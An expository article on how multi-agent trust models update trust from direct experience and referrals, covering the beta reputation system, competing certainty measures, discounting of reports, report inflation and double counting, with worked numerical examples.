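# Updating trust from referrals and direct experience in multi-agent systems

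## The agents, the counts and the beta distribution

In a multi-agent system, independent agents deal with one another with no common authority over them. The agents may be software programs, or people and firms trading online. Each has to decide whom to rely on, and a trust model helps by turning a record of past dealings into an estimate of how another agent will behave next time. An agent can count the outcomes of its own dealings with the other party and ask third parties about theirs. Much of the research concerns what to do when this evidence conflicts.

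"Trust" in this literature mostly means an estimated probability. Jøsang, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, distinguishes this estimate from the decision to rely on someone. In his example, people in a fire drill would refuse to climb down from a third-floor window on an old rope that looked rotten. Trapped by a real fire, the same people might well use the rope, although they think it no safer. The trust models described here produce the estimate, but the decision also depends on what is at stake.

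### Client, provider and referrer

Suppose a buyer on an online marketplace is thinking of ordering from a seller. The buyer is the *client*, the agent that holds a trust value and updates it. The seller is the *provider*, whose future behaviour the client wants to predict. The buyer asks an earlier customer about the seller, and that customer is a *referrer*.

The client (the buyer) has ordered from the provider (the seller) before and remembers r good transactions and s bad ones. These are the client's *direct counts*, (r, s). The referrer (the earlier customer) claims to have had r′ good transactions and s′ bad ones. This is the *report*, (r′, s′), and the client cannot inspect the transactions behind it. The client computes *direct trust* from its own counts and *indirect trust* from reports. Other papers call the client a truster or user, the provider a trustee, and the referrer a witness,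 adviser or recommender. The *target* of an update rule is the agent whose trust value the rule revises, either the provider or the referrer.

Being a good provider and being a good referrer are different skills. In Jøsang's example, Alice needs a car mechanic and asks Bob, who recommends Eric. Alice has to trust Eric to repair cars, but she only has to trust Bob to know who repairs them well, and Bob may be bad at repairing them himself. The subject has to match too. If Alice trusts Bob only with childcare, his recommendation of Eric as a mechanic gives her no basis for deciding whether to take her car to Eric.

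A client therefore has more than one thing to revise after a transaction. Suppose the buyer orders again and the parcel never arrives. The buyer should presumably trust the seller less, but has to work out how much less. The buyer also has to decide how much to trust the earlier customer, who had praised this seller, and, if the seller was reliable for years and has only lately gone wrong, how much of the old record to keep in the count. These calculations are separate, but their results interact, because trust in a referrer determines how far the referrer's next report should move trust in a provider.

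### Origins and present use

The problem grew out of work on referral networks, in which agents help one another find someone with relevant experience. In *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh (2002) had agents follow chains of up to six referrals to reach witnesses who had dealt with the provider. Each agent modeled its acquaintances' ability to serve separately from their ability to refer. Yu and Singh used Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents evidence in a way that distinguishes ignorance from disbelief. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a simpler method for e-commerce that adds up good and bad feedback and uses the totals to set the parameters of a beta distribution. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014) then treated updating as a separate problem in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, which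 first appeared in 2011. They objected that existing models revised trust by rules of thumb with hand-tuned parameters, and that the Beta Reputation System could not revise trust in referrers based on the accuracy of their reports.

The 2002 system is still in use, now often with language models as the agents. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran repeated five-party negotiations in which one party covertly tried to prevent any agreement. After each game the language model reported how many positive and negative observations it had made of each counterpart, and a version of Jøsang and Ismail's rule turned the counts into trust. The best of the three assessment methods varied with the language model, but the beta rule reliably detected the saboteur in every condition. Detection alone did not significantly improve outcomes. Trust raised agreement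 rates, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents also had explicit guidance on how to use it. *MiniRep* (2026) includes the beta rule as a baseline for weighting agents in a debate, and *Deliberative Curation* (2026) uses it to score contributors to a shared knowledge base.

### From counts to a distribution

All these systems use the same piece of probability theory. Let x be the probability that any given transaction with the provider turns out well. The client does not know x, so it keeps a probability distribution over the values x might take, from 0 to 1, and updates that distribution after each transaction.

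Before any evidence the client treats every rate as equally likely, so the distribution is flat: f(x) = 1. This is the *uniform prior*. Now r good and s bad transactions come in. If the true rate were x, any particular sequence containing r good and s bad outcomes would have probability

$$x^{r}(1-x)^{s}.$$

The number of possible orders does not involve x, so it cancels in what follows. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

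$$f(x \mid r,s)=\frac{x^{r}(1-x)^{s}}{\int_0^1 y^{r}(1-y)^{s}\,dy}.$$

The result is the *beta distribution* with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, or Beta(r+1, s+1) for short. For whole-number counts the integral in the denominator equals r! s!/(r+s+1)!. To get the mean, put one more factor of x into the numerator and integrate, which raises r by one in the same expression:

$$E[x]=\frac{(r+1)!\,s!/(r+s+2)!}{r!\,s!/(r+s+1)!}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

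This mean is also the probability that the next transaction will be good, and it is the basic formula of the Beta Reputation System. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad give Beta(8, 2) and a mean of 0.8. To display ratings to human users, they rescale the mean to run from −1 to 1, which gives (r − s)/(r + s + 2), or 0.6 in this example.

The added 1 and 2 come from the uniform prior, which has the same effect as if the client had seen one good and one bad transaction before it started counting. A stranger therefore gets 0.5, and a single good outcome raises that to 0.67 rather than 1. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the formula in the eighteenth century while working out how sure one should be that the sun will rise tomorrow.

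To update on direct experience, a client adds 1 to r after a good transaction or to s after a bad one. If its first transaction goes well and the next four go badly, its trust moves from 0.50 to 0.67, then to 0.50, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.29. Had the good transaction come last, the intermediate values would differ but the final value would still be 0.29, because the formula uses only the totals.

The mean leaves out how spread out the distribution is. Putting in a second factor of x gives the mean of x², and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

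$$\mathrm{Var}[x]=\frac{(r+1)(s+1)}{(r+s+2)^2\,(r+s+3)}.$$

Wang and colleagues show why the amount of evidence matters by comparing two providers, one with 1 good outcome in 2 transactions and the other with 100 in 200. Both have an observed rate and a mean of one half, but the variance is 0.05 for the short record and about 0.0012 for the long one (standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.035). After two transactions, the client can put only about 30% probability on the true rate lying between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with more than 99% after two hundred. One more bad transaction would lower the first estimate from 0.50 to 0.40 but hardly change the second. Trust models often summarize this difference in a single number, the *certainty* of an estimate.

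The papers sometimes confuse the mean of the curve with its peak. Jøsang and Ismail describe 0.8 as the most likely value after seven good outcomes and one bad, but 0.8 is the mean, and the curve peaks at 7/8, or 0.875. Wang and colleagues give r/(r+s) as the expected value, although under their uniform prior it is the peak. With hundreds of transactions, the two values are nearly equal. With one good outcome in five, the peak is at 0.20 and the mean is 0.29, so a comparison between two update rules can easily mislead if one starts from the peak and the other from the mean.

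### What the model takes for granted

In *On Beta Models with Trust Chains*, Muller and Schweitzer write the model's assumptions as axioms and state the theorem that the beta distribution follows from them. This is useful because most disputes about update rules are about which assumption has failed.

The uniform prior is the easiest to change. Muller and Schweitzer allow a different prior where statistics about the population exist, and Jøsang gives a formula for it. If a is the average rate of good outcomes in the community and C is the weight of the prior, the estimate becomes (r + Ca)/(r + s + C). With C = 2 and a = 0.5, this is the ordinary formula. In a market where sellers deliver well 90% of the time, a client with one good transaction and four bad ones would estimate 0.40 instead of 0.29. With a hundred good transactions and a hundred bad ones, the same change moves the estimate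 by less than half a percentage point. The choice of prior therefore matters for newcomers and short records, which is also when a client is most likely to ask for referrals.

The likelihood assumes two outcomes, good or bad. Real transactions are often in between, and Jøsang and Ismail let a client enter fractions, so that a half-satisfactory purchase counts as (0.5, 0.5). This works arithmetically but loses information. Ten mediocre purchases add up to (5, 5), and so do five excellent and five terrible ones, though few buyers would be indifferent between the two sellers. Jøsang handles graded ratings with the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Wang and colleagues keep two outcomes and convert Amazon's star ratings into counts. A rating of 2 out of 5 becomes (2.5, 7.5), which gives one rating the weight of ten transactions.

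The model also assumes that each provider's rate x never changes. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, report that many researchers regard this as a serious limitation, and give the example of an agent that switches between an "on-service" mode and a "do-not-disturb" mode. No single rate describes such an agent, and a long record averages over the two modes. The usual remedy is to give old counts less weight over time.

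The model also requires *independent transactions*, meaning that, given x, the outcome of one transaction carries no information about the outcome of another. A seller who ships five orders from the same faulty batch violates this requirement, because the client counts five bad outcomes that had a single cause. Muller and Schweitzer's axioms also require that the number of transactions not depend on x. If good sellers attract repeat business, a long record is weak evidence that the seller is good, whatever the outcomes in it, and the beta formula ignores this evidence.

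The last assumption, *equal treatment of all clients*, matters mainly when a client uses referrals, because a referrer's experience is evidence about the client's prospects only if the provider behaves the same way toward both. Wang and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, giving the example of a service provider that does not favour some of its customers. The client and the referrer also have to agree on what counts as good. Jøsang points out that people judge music files by taste, while everyone judges a file with a virus to be bad, and that reputation systems are built for the second kind of judgement. Yu and Singh were less willing to assume equal treatment. They took trustworthiness to depend partly on the particular pair of agents, and their agents consulted witnesses only about providers they had never dealt with.

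### A report of (8, 2) against a record of (1, 4)

For example, a referrer might report eight good transactions with a provider and two bad, while the client itself has had one good and four bad. Jøsang and Ismail combine feedback from several sources by adding the counts, which here gives nine good and six bad.

| Evidence | Counts | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
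| Referrer's report alone | (8, 2) | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Client's own counts alone | (1, 4) | Beta(2, 5) | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Both, by simple addition | (9, 6) | Beta(10, 7) | 0.59 | 0.12 |

The choice between these figures can change what the client does. Muller and Schweitzer illustrate the beta model with a classroom game in which a student who trusts a classmate gains two points if it goes well and loses one if it does not. If the student declines, their score stays the same. Trusting therefore gains points on average when the chance of success is above one third. The client should decline if it uses only its own counts, which give an expected loss of 0.14 points, but accept if it uses the combined counts, which give an expected gain of 0.76.

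Muller and Schweitzer prove that a client can add the counts from two separate batches of its own transactions, because correctly merging the two resulting distributions yields exactly the distribution for the summed counts. But their proof covers only direct evidence, and they say the beta model needs an extension before it can admit recommendations. Adding a referrer's report to the client's own counts treats the referrer's ten transactions as if the client had made them itself.

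That could be wrong in several ways, most of which pull the estimate down toward 0.29. The referrer may be lying. Jøsang and Ismail recall three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 US dollars; two had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales first. An honest referrer can also mislead, if the seller gives that customer better service or if the eight good transactions all date from a time when the seller was better. The client also can't check how many transactions the referrer claims. A referrer who reported (80, 20) instead of (8, 2) would be claiming the same success rate, but simple addition would give (81, 24) and a mean of 0.77, and the client's own experience would barely affect the result.

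It is also unsafe to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second referrer also reports (8, 2), but is only repeating the first. Adding both reports gives (17, 8) and a mean of 0.67, although nobody has made any further transactions. Jøsang and Ismail therefore require the sources they combine to be independent. Jøsang asks that referrals rest only on first-hand experience, and Yu and Singh likewise forbid agents to pass on beliefs that already include others' testimony.

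There is also a case for a figure nearer 0.75. Five transactions are not many, the referrer claims twice as many, and bad luck could have given the client a poor record with a decent seller. If the report is accurate and both customers face the same rate, Beta(9, 3) implies that a client making five purchases would see at most one good outcome about 3.6% of the time. That is unlikely enough to make a lie, a change in the seller or unequal treatment more plausible than it was before the client compared the two records. Luck is still possible, especially if the client has consulted dozens of referrers and would expect an occasional coincidence. The client cannot tell from the four numbers alone which explanation is right, and needs further evidence about the referrer or more transactions with the seller.

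## How much evidence stands behind an estimate

The variance of a beta distribution reflects how much evidence the client has, but most trust models use certainty instead because they need a number between 0 and 1 to multiply by. The client needs this number when it only partly trusts the referrer, not when it simply adds counts. Many rules then scale down the report's certainty but leave its success rate unchanged, so the report enters the client's total as if it described fewer transactions.

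Certainty also sets how much a referrer stands to gain or lose. Wang and colleagues give the example of two referrers who report (0, 1) and (0, 100) for a provider whose record turns out to be (10, 0), or ten good transactions and no bad ones. Both are wrong, but the first claimed far less evidence. When the client checks a report, it adds a fraction of a transaction to the referrer's own record, and that fraction is at most the report's certainty. By their definition, the certainties are 0.25 and 0.95, so the maximum penalty for a bad report is almost four times as large for the second referrer. Reporting (0, 1000) instead of (0, 100) raises that maximum by only about 5%, although a client that simply added up reports would count ten times as many bad transactions.

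### Two definitions of certainty

Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, makes certainty depend only on the total number of transactions:

$$c_J(r,s)=\frac{r+s}{r+s+2}.$$

The formula n/(n + 2), where n is the number of transactions, gives 0.33 for one transaction, 0.83 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. The 2 is the weight of the uniform prior. A 1998 version used 1 instead, which would give 0.91 for ten transactions, so the absolute value matters little.

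Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, start from the shape of the distribution instead. A client that knows nothing has the flat density f(x) = 1, and evidence pushes the density above 1 in some places and below 1 in others. Their certainty is half the area between the two curves:

$$c(r,s)=\frac12\int_0^1 |f(x)-1|\,dx.$$

Both curves enclose an area of 1, so the area gained above the flat line equals the area lost below it. Halving the integral avoids counting the same shift twice. The result is how much of the total probability the evidence has moved.

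The case (0, 1) is easy to do by hand. After a single bad transaction the density is f(x) = 2(1 − x), a straight line that falls from 2 to 0 and crosses the flat line at x = 1/2. The difference |f(x) − 1| is |1 − 2x|, which makes two triangles, each with base 1/2 and height 1. Each has area 1/4, so the integral is 1/2 and the certainty is 0.25. The same calculation for n bad transactions and no good ones (or the reverse) gives

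$$c(0,n)=\frac{n}{(n+1)^{1+1/n}},$$

which is 0.53 for four transactions and 0.72 for ten. Mixed records need numerical integration.

Wang and Singh motivate the definition with a bin of black and white balls. Suppose the bin holds ten balls, and we know only that at least three are white and at least two are black. The chance of drawing a white ball is then between 0.3 and 0.8. A density of 2 over that range and 0 elsewhere has a certainty of 0.5, which matches the fact that five of the ten balls are accounted for.

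The two definitions part ways over *conflict*, which Wang and Singh measure as the smaller of the two shares, good or bad, in the record. It is 0 for a unanimous record and 0.5 for an even split. Jøsang's formula gives 0.83 for both (5, 5) and (8, 2), since each has ten transactions. Wang and Singh's gives about 0.45 for (5, 5) and 0.52 for (8, 2). (They print 0.46 for the first, and 0.70 for (50, 50), where their own integral comes to about 0.76.)

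### More evidence and more conflict

Wang and Singh prove that their measure of certainty rises with the total amount of evidence if the ratio of good to bad stays fixed. They also prove that if the total stays fixed, certainty falls as the record gets closer to an even split, and is lowest when r = s.

The proof of the first result is short enough to sketch. Let A and B be the two points where the density crosses 1. Certainty is then the area of f(x) − 1 between A and B. As the total t grows, A and B move, but this has no first-order effect on the area, because f(x) − 1 is zero at both points. What remains is the change in the density itself. With α = r/t fixed, f(x) is proportional to h(x) raised to the power t, where h(x) = x^α(1 − x)^(1−α), and differentiating gives

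$$c'(t)=\int_A^B\!\int_0^1 f(x)f(y)\,\ln\frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\,dy\,dx.$$

When y also lies between A and B, swapping x and y flips the sign of the logarithm, so those contributions cancel. When y lies outside that interval, h(x) is larger than h(y) because the density is above 1 at x and below 1 at y. The remaining contributions are therefore positive, and certainty rises.

Neither result covers the ordinary case in which the total and the ratio change together. When they do, certainty can fall as evidence comes in. Wang and Singh plot ten bad transactions followed by ten good ones. Their measure climbs to 0.72 over the bad transactions. Over the good ones it falls to 0.56, while Jøsang's rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Certainty by Wang and Singh's measure also falls slightly in the running example, from 0.522 for the report of (8, 2) alone to 0.519 when the client's own (1, 4) is added.

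### From counts to belief triples and back

Trust models often write the same information as a triple ⟨b, d, u⟩: belief that the provider will behave well, disbelief, and uncertainty, which together sum to 1. Uncertainty is one minus certainty. Belief and disbelief divide the certainty in proportion to the good and bad transactions:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s}\,c,\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s}\,c,\qquad u=1-c.$$

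With Jøsang's certainty this becomes belief b = r/(r+s+2), disbelief d = s/(r+s+2) and uncertainty u = 2/(r+s+2). He derives the mapping by requiring that the triple and the beta distribution have the same mean, that belief grow with r and disbelief with s, and that uncertainty shrink with both. Under the uniform prior, the mean is belief plus half the uncertainty. The report of (8, 2) becomes ⟨0.67, 0.17, 0.17⟩, and 0.67 plus half of 0.17 matches the beta mean of 0.75, up to rounding.

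Wang and Singh's certainty turns the same report into ⟨0.42, 0.10, 0.48⟩, and the client's own (1, 4) into ⟨0.08, 0.33, 0.59⟩. The report's triple preserves the observed rate, b/(b + d) = 0.8, which is the peak of the distribution rather than its mean. *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, an earlier version from 2007, used the mean, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), to divide the certainty between b and d. Wang and Singh dropped this in 2010 because discounting can shrink a report to less than one transaction, and the added 1 and 2 would then outweigh the evidence.

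Jøsang's mapping converts a triple back to counts with the formulas r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u. Wang and Singh's mapping has no such formula, so they search for the counts. The ratio is b/(b + d). The total is the number of transactions that gives a certainty of 1 − u at that ratio, and the first monotonicity result guarantees that there is exactly one. The algorithm tries a total, checks whether its certainty is too high or too low, and halves the interval until it is narrow enough. Converting between the two forms is useful because triples are easy to discount and counts are easy to add.

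Two agents that exchange triples should agree on a mapping. If a referrer encodes (8, 2) by Wang and Singh's method and the client decodes it by Jøsang's, the client recovers about two transactions instead of ten. If the methods are swapped, it recovers roughly 160.

### Should conflict lower certainty?

In 2007, Wang and Singh argued for their measure of certainty from an intuition. If Alice has dealt with Bob four times, they wrote, it "seems uncontroversial" that she is most certain when all four dealings went the same way and least certain when they split evenly. Their measure gives 0.53 when all four agree, 0.35 for a three-to-one split and 0.29 for an even split. Jøsang's measure gives the same value in all three cases, and they objected that he had no mathematical justification for it.

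The intuition is less clear for a provider with a record of (500, 500). The client knows this provider very well but has no idea what will happen next time. For a single transaction, it should bet as it would on a stranger, since both have a mean of 0.5. If certainty meant the ability to predict the next outcome, it would stay low here however much evidence came in. Muller makes this point in *An Unforeseen Equivalence between Uncertainty and Entropy* using entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. Averaged over the flat distribution, the entropy of a single outcome is 0.72 bits. As evidence accumulates that a provider succeeds half the time, the average rises toward 1 bit, the value for a fair coin, so a client using this measure would seem to know less as it gained evidence.

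Wang and Singh's certainty measure does not have this defect. It gives the (500, 500) provider 0.91, about the same as an unbroken run of 52 good transactions. The two distributions have standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.018, so both records estimate the provider's rate about equally precisely. A rate near one half takes many more transactions to estimate than a rate near 0 or 1, because the outcomes vary more. Conflicting outcomes therefore lower the certainty, but this effect shrinks as the record grows.

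Jøsang's measure turns out to have a justification too. Muller imagines drawing two rates, x and y, independently from the client's beta distribution, and asks how badly y would predict an outcome that x generates. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

Averaged over all pairs, the first term is (s + 1)/(r + s + 2)² and the second is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)². Their sum is 1/(r + s + 2), which does not depend on the ratio of good to bad. Jøsang's uncertainty is exactly twice this. Muller calls the result surprising and admits that the proof gives little insight into why it holds. Part of the reason is probably that the divergence between rates of 0.01 and 0.03 is more than ten times the divergence between 0.50 and 0.52. Unanimous records produce narrower distributions, but these lie near 0 or 1, where small differences in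 rate produce larger divergences.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure the distance between two rates and partly about whether new evidence may ever reduce certainty. Muller requires that it never does, and rejects the entropy of the rate itself as a measure because seven good transactions supply 1.74 bits of information about the rate, and one bad transaction after them cuts this to 1.15. Wang and Singh reply, in effect, that conflicting evidence can and should reduce certainty. The beta distribution supports them if certainty is judged by its width. In their example of ten bad and ten good transactions, its standard deviation rises from 0.077 after the first ten to 0.104 after all twenty.

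Which measure is better probably depends on what it is used for. When a client adds one more transaction to its record, that transaction's weight in the mean is 1/(r + s + 3), which depends on the total and not on conflict. Jøsang's version is therefore the natural one for deciding how much a record should resist new evidence. But a report of (8, 2) is a sharper claim about the provider than (5, 5), so it seems fair for the referrer to receive a larger reward or penalty for it.

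Wang and Singh also offer experimental evidence, but it does not settle much. They predicted each new rating of five Amazon sellers from earlier ratings. Their model's average error across the sellers was 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the plain average rating and 0.40 for Jøsang's 1998 version. Both trust models used the belief component b, the observed rate multiplied by the certainty, as the forecast. This is always below the observed rate, and Wang and Singh's forecast is the lowest of the three. The sellers had mostly high ratings, so it is hard to see from the formulas why the lowest forecast had the smallest error.

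Both definitions miss another kind of conflict, disagreement between sources. The client's (1, 4) and the referrer's (8, 2) add up to (9, 6), but so do (3, 2) and (6, 4), which both give a rate of 60%. The total has the same certainty whether or not the sources agree, so a client can detect a contradiction only by comparing the records before adding them.

In *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018) measure two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Vacuity*, the u of Jøsang's triple, is a lack of evidence, and *dissonance* comes from evidence that supports incompatible conclusions. A stranger has full vacuity and no dissonance, while the (500, 500) provider has almost no vacuity and high dissonance.

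### Certainty within a chosen margin

Another option is to calculate how likely the estimate is to be close enough to the true value. *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) does this in a trust model called TRAVOS. The client picks a margin ε, and its confidence is the posterior probability that the provider's true rate lies within ε of the mean. If its confidence based on its own transactions is below a preset minimum, the client asks other agents for reports.

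| Record | Mean | Jøsang | Wang and Singh | Probability that x is within 0.1 of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| (1, 4) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| (5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| (8, 2) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| (9, 6) | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| (500, 500) | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.91 | above 0.999 |

This measure is also lower for (5, 5) than for (8, 2), but unlike Wang and Singh's it rises slightly when the client merges the report with its own record. It is the easiest of the three to interpret, though with a margin of 0.1 a client with no evidence has a confidence of 0.20 rather than zero. Confidence also depends heavily on the margin. At 0.01, even the (500, 500) provider gets only 0.47. A client that only wants to avoid dishonest sellers can use a wide margin, while one choosing between sellers who deliver 90% and 92% of the time needs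 a narrow margin and many more transactions.

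## Discounting a report and adding it to one's own counts

A client that half trusts a referrer can count each reported transaction as half a transaction and add the result to its own record. Most trust models use some version of this procedure. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the client's estimate becomes

$$\frac{r+wr'+1}{r+s+w(r'+s')+2}.$$

In the running example, a weight of one half turns the report of (8, 2) into (4, 1). Adding the client's own (1, 4) gives (5, 5) and a mean of 0.50, compared with 0.29 from the client's counts alone and 0.59 from adding the report undiscounted.

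When the client's own record is this short, even a small weight on the report can change the client's decision. In Muller and Schweitzer's classroom game, where trusting is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one third, any weight above 1/14 would lead the client to accept instead of declining. The rules below differ mainly in how they turn trust in the referrer into a weight.

### Multiplying beliefs

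Wang and Singh (2006), in *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System*, defined two operators for the job. *Concatenation* discounts a report, and *aggregation* adds the counts from different sources. Concatenation works on belief triples. If the report's triple is ⟨b′, d′, u′⟩ and the client's belief in the referrer is b_R, the discounted triple is

$$b=b_R\,b',\qquad d=b_R\,d',\qquad u=1-b_R\,b'-b_R\,d'.$$

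Disbelief and uncertainty about the referrer both become uncertainty about the provider, so praise from a known liar adds no evidence for or against the provider. The client then converts the discounted triple back into counts and adds them to its own.

Jøsang and Ismail use the same multiplication in the Beta Reputation System, but with Jøsang's mapping between triples and counts, which gives a formula. If the client's record with the referrer is (r_R, s_R), the report (r′, s′) shrinks to

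$$\frac{2r_R}{(s_R+2)(r'+s'+2)+2r_R}\,(r',s').$$

Suppose the client has checked two of this referrer's earlier reports and found one accurate and one inaccurate, so the referrer's record is (1, 1). Wang and Singh's measure gives that record a certainty of 0.19, half of which is belief, so b_R is 0.096. The discounted report is ⟨0.04, 0.01, 0.95⟩, which converts back to counts of about (0.18, 0.05). The ten reported transactions now count as less than a quarter of one transaction, and the client's estimate moves only from 0.29 to 0.30.

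The report shrinks this much for two reasons. First, belief is low for any agent with a short record, even though the mean of (1, 1) is 0.5. Second, certainty rises much faster with the first few transactions than with later ones, so cutting the report's certainty to a tenth removes about 98% of its transactions. The report loses some evidence even when the client trusts the referrer highly. In a worked example from 2010, Wang and Singh discount a report of (1, 4) by a belief of 0.9 and are left with (0.78, 3.13), a loss of more than a fifth.

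The second loss is avoidable. *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks* (Hang, Wang and Singh, 2008) multiplies the reported counts by b_R and leaves the triple unchanged. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) generalises this to any function that turns the referrer's triple into a weight between 0 and 1. One suggested function gives the referrer the benefit of the doubt by using the mean instead of the belief, which produces the weight of one half for a referrer at (1, 1).

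| Rule, for a referrer trusted at (1, 1) | Multiplier | What remains of (8, 2) | Total with (1, 4) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply counts by the mean | 0.50 | (4, 1) | (5, 5) | 0.50 |
| Multiply counts by belief (Hang and colleagues) | 0.096 | (0.77, 0.19) | (1.77, 4.19) | 0.35 |
| Multiply the triple by belief (Jøsang and Ismail) | 0.25 | (0.42, 0.11) | (1.42, 4.11) | 0.32 |
| Multiply the triple by belief (Wang and Singh) | 0.096 | (0.18, 0.05) | (1.18, 4.05) | 0.30 |

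In the classroom game, the same evidence would lead the client to accept under the first two rules and decline under the other two. The beta distribution does not determine which rule is correct. Škorić and colleagues point out that multiplying by belief is not obviously correct, and that using the mean would make as much sense.

### Splitting and inflating a report

When a client multiplies triples, the result depends on whether the referrer sends its evidence in one report or several. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, the single report of (8, 2) leaves 0.53 of a transaction. If the same referrer sends a separate message for each of the ten transactions, each leaves 0.18, for a total of 1.82. Škorić and colleagues give the example of Bob, who tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities on Monday and again on Tuesday. Alice ends up with a belief of 0.31 if she discounts the two days' results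 separately, but 0.23 if Bob combines them first. Multiplying counts gives the same result either way, since half of five transactions plus half of another five is half of ten.

But multiplying a referrer's counts by a weight does not limit how much the referrer can contribute. If the referrer claims (8000, 2000), a weight of one half still leaves (4000, 1000) and raises the mean to 0.80.

Multiplying triples limits how much a report can add. In Jøsang and Ismail's formula, the total after discounting can never exceed 2r_R/(s_R + 2), however many transactions the referrer claims. For a referrer at (1, 1), that is two thirds of a transaction. Under Wang and Singh's operator, the certainty of the discounted report can't exceed b_R, which for the same referrer allows about half a transaction. This fits the claim in Wang and Singh's 2006 paper that malicious agents have limited effects. But the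 limit rises with trust. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, a referrer with a record of (100, 0) can contribute nearly a hundred transactions, and if it claims (8000, 2000), the client's estimate goes to 0.77. A dishonest referrer could therefore build up a good record and then exaggerate.

Škorić and colleagues regard the ceiling as a defect, because most of a long and honest record is discarded. (They put the limit for a referrer with no bad record at a quarter of r_R, but the formula gives r_R.) A client can't keep the ceiling and also count ten messages reporting one transaction each the same as one message reporting ten, because that requires the surviving evidence to grow in proportion to the number claimed. A client that multiplies counts probably needs a separate cap on the total number of transactions it will accept from each referrer. Jøsang and Ismail suggest a weaker measure, which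 is to fix the weight of each piece of feedback, perhaps according to the value of the transaction. This stops a referrer from inflating one message but not from sending more.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Discounting does not prevent double counting. If two referrers, each with a weight of one half, repeat the same customer's report of (8, 2), each adds (4, 1) and the mean is again 0.59, as if the client had trusted the original customer completely.

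Hang and colleagues give a larger example. One witness has a record of (50, 5) with the provider, and the client can reach that witness through three chains of acquaintances with beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. A second witness, trusted at 0.9, has a record of (20, 0). Together the witnesses have seen 70 good transactions and 5 bad ones, but discounting along every chain and adding the results gives (118, 10). The first witness's record is counted twice because the three weights sum to 2.

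Their remedy is a third operator, *selection*, which keeps only the most trusted chain to each witness. In this example that would give (58, 4). Selection is safe, but it discards the other chains' information about the witness's reliability. Škorić and colleagues instead combine all the chains into one trust value for the witness, turn that into a weight no greater than 1, and apply it once to the witness's record. They define double counting as adding evidence that rests on dependent observations. A client that multiplies counts can therefore safely use the same trust value to weigh two different sets of transactions. If it multiplies triples, its evidence about the referrer enters the result (which is why r_R sets the ceiling above), so using one referrer's trust value twice counts some of that evidence twice.

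Both remedies require knowing who made the original observations. They fail if a referrer passes off someone else's experience as its own or if a customer reports under two names. The counts don't show when either has happened.

### Trust in a provider and trust in a referrer

The weight given to a report should come from the referrer's record as a referrer. Subjective logic, Jøsang's calculus of belief triples, distinguishes trust in someone as a referrer (*referral trust*) from trust in a provider (*functional trust*). Many systems merge the two. According to Škorić and colleagues, reputation models that pass trust through a network, as Google's PageRank passes importance between web pages, usually assume that people who are honest in their transactions are also honest in their ratings.

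Discounting a seller's reports by its sales record is risky, because the client may never have checked anything that seller said about other sellers. Suppose the client has bought from a rival of the provider a hundred times without a problem, and the rival now reports (0, 10) for the provider. If the client uses (100, 0) as the rival's record in Jøsang and Ismail's formula, almost nine of the ten bad transactions still count, and the client's estimate for the provider falls from 0.29 to 0.13. With a separate record for referrals, the rival would start at (0, 0), the client's belief in it as a referrer would be zero, and the report would have no effect. But if every new referrer starts at (0, 0), the client also ignores honest newcomers until it has some way to check them.

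### Chains of referrals

If the client doesn't know the witness, it can discount the report once for each referral in the chain leading to the witness. Each of those links needs referral trust, while the final link, from the witness to the provider, is functional trust. If each link has a belief of 0.8, the belief over three links is about 0.51.

The amount of evidence left at the end of a chain depends heavily on the discounting rule. Škorić and colleagues tested a network of seven agents in which every link rested on 10,000 good transactions and no bad ones. Multiplying triples left about 2,000 transactions at the far end, after they removed a link to prevent double counting, while multiplying counts by belief left 9,998. In another test with weaker links, they increased the witness's bad transactions from 90 to 900. The remaining evidence stayed at about 0.32 of a transaction when they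 multiplied triples, but rose from 42 transactions to 379 when they multiplied counts. They also ran the rules on file-sharing data covering 10,364 nodes, grouped into 200 clusters. Multiplying counts by belief reached a stable answer in 47 rounds, but multiplying triples along every chain had not met their stopping test after 1,000 rounds. Multiplying counts did better on consistency and speed, but the tests did not measure accuracy, because the true trustworthiness of the agents was unknown and Škorić and colleagues left attacks by dishonest agents for later work.

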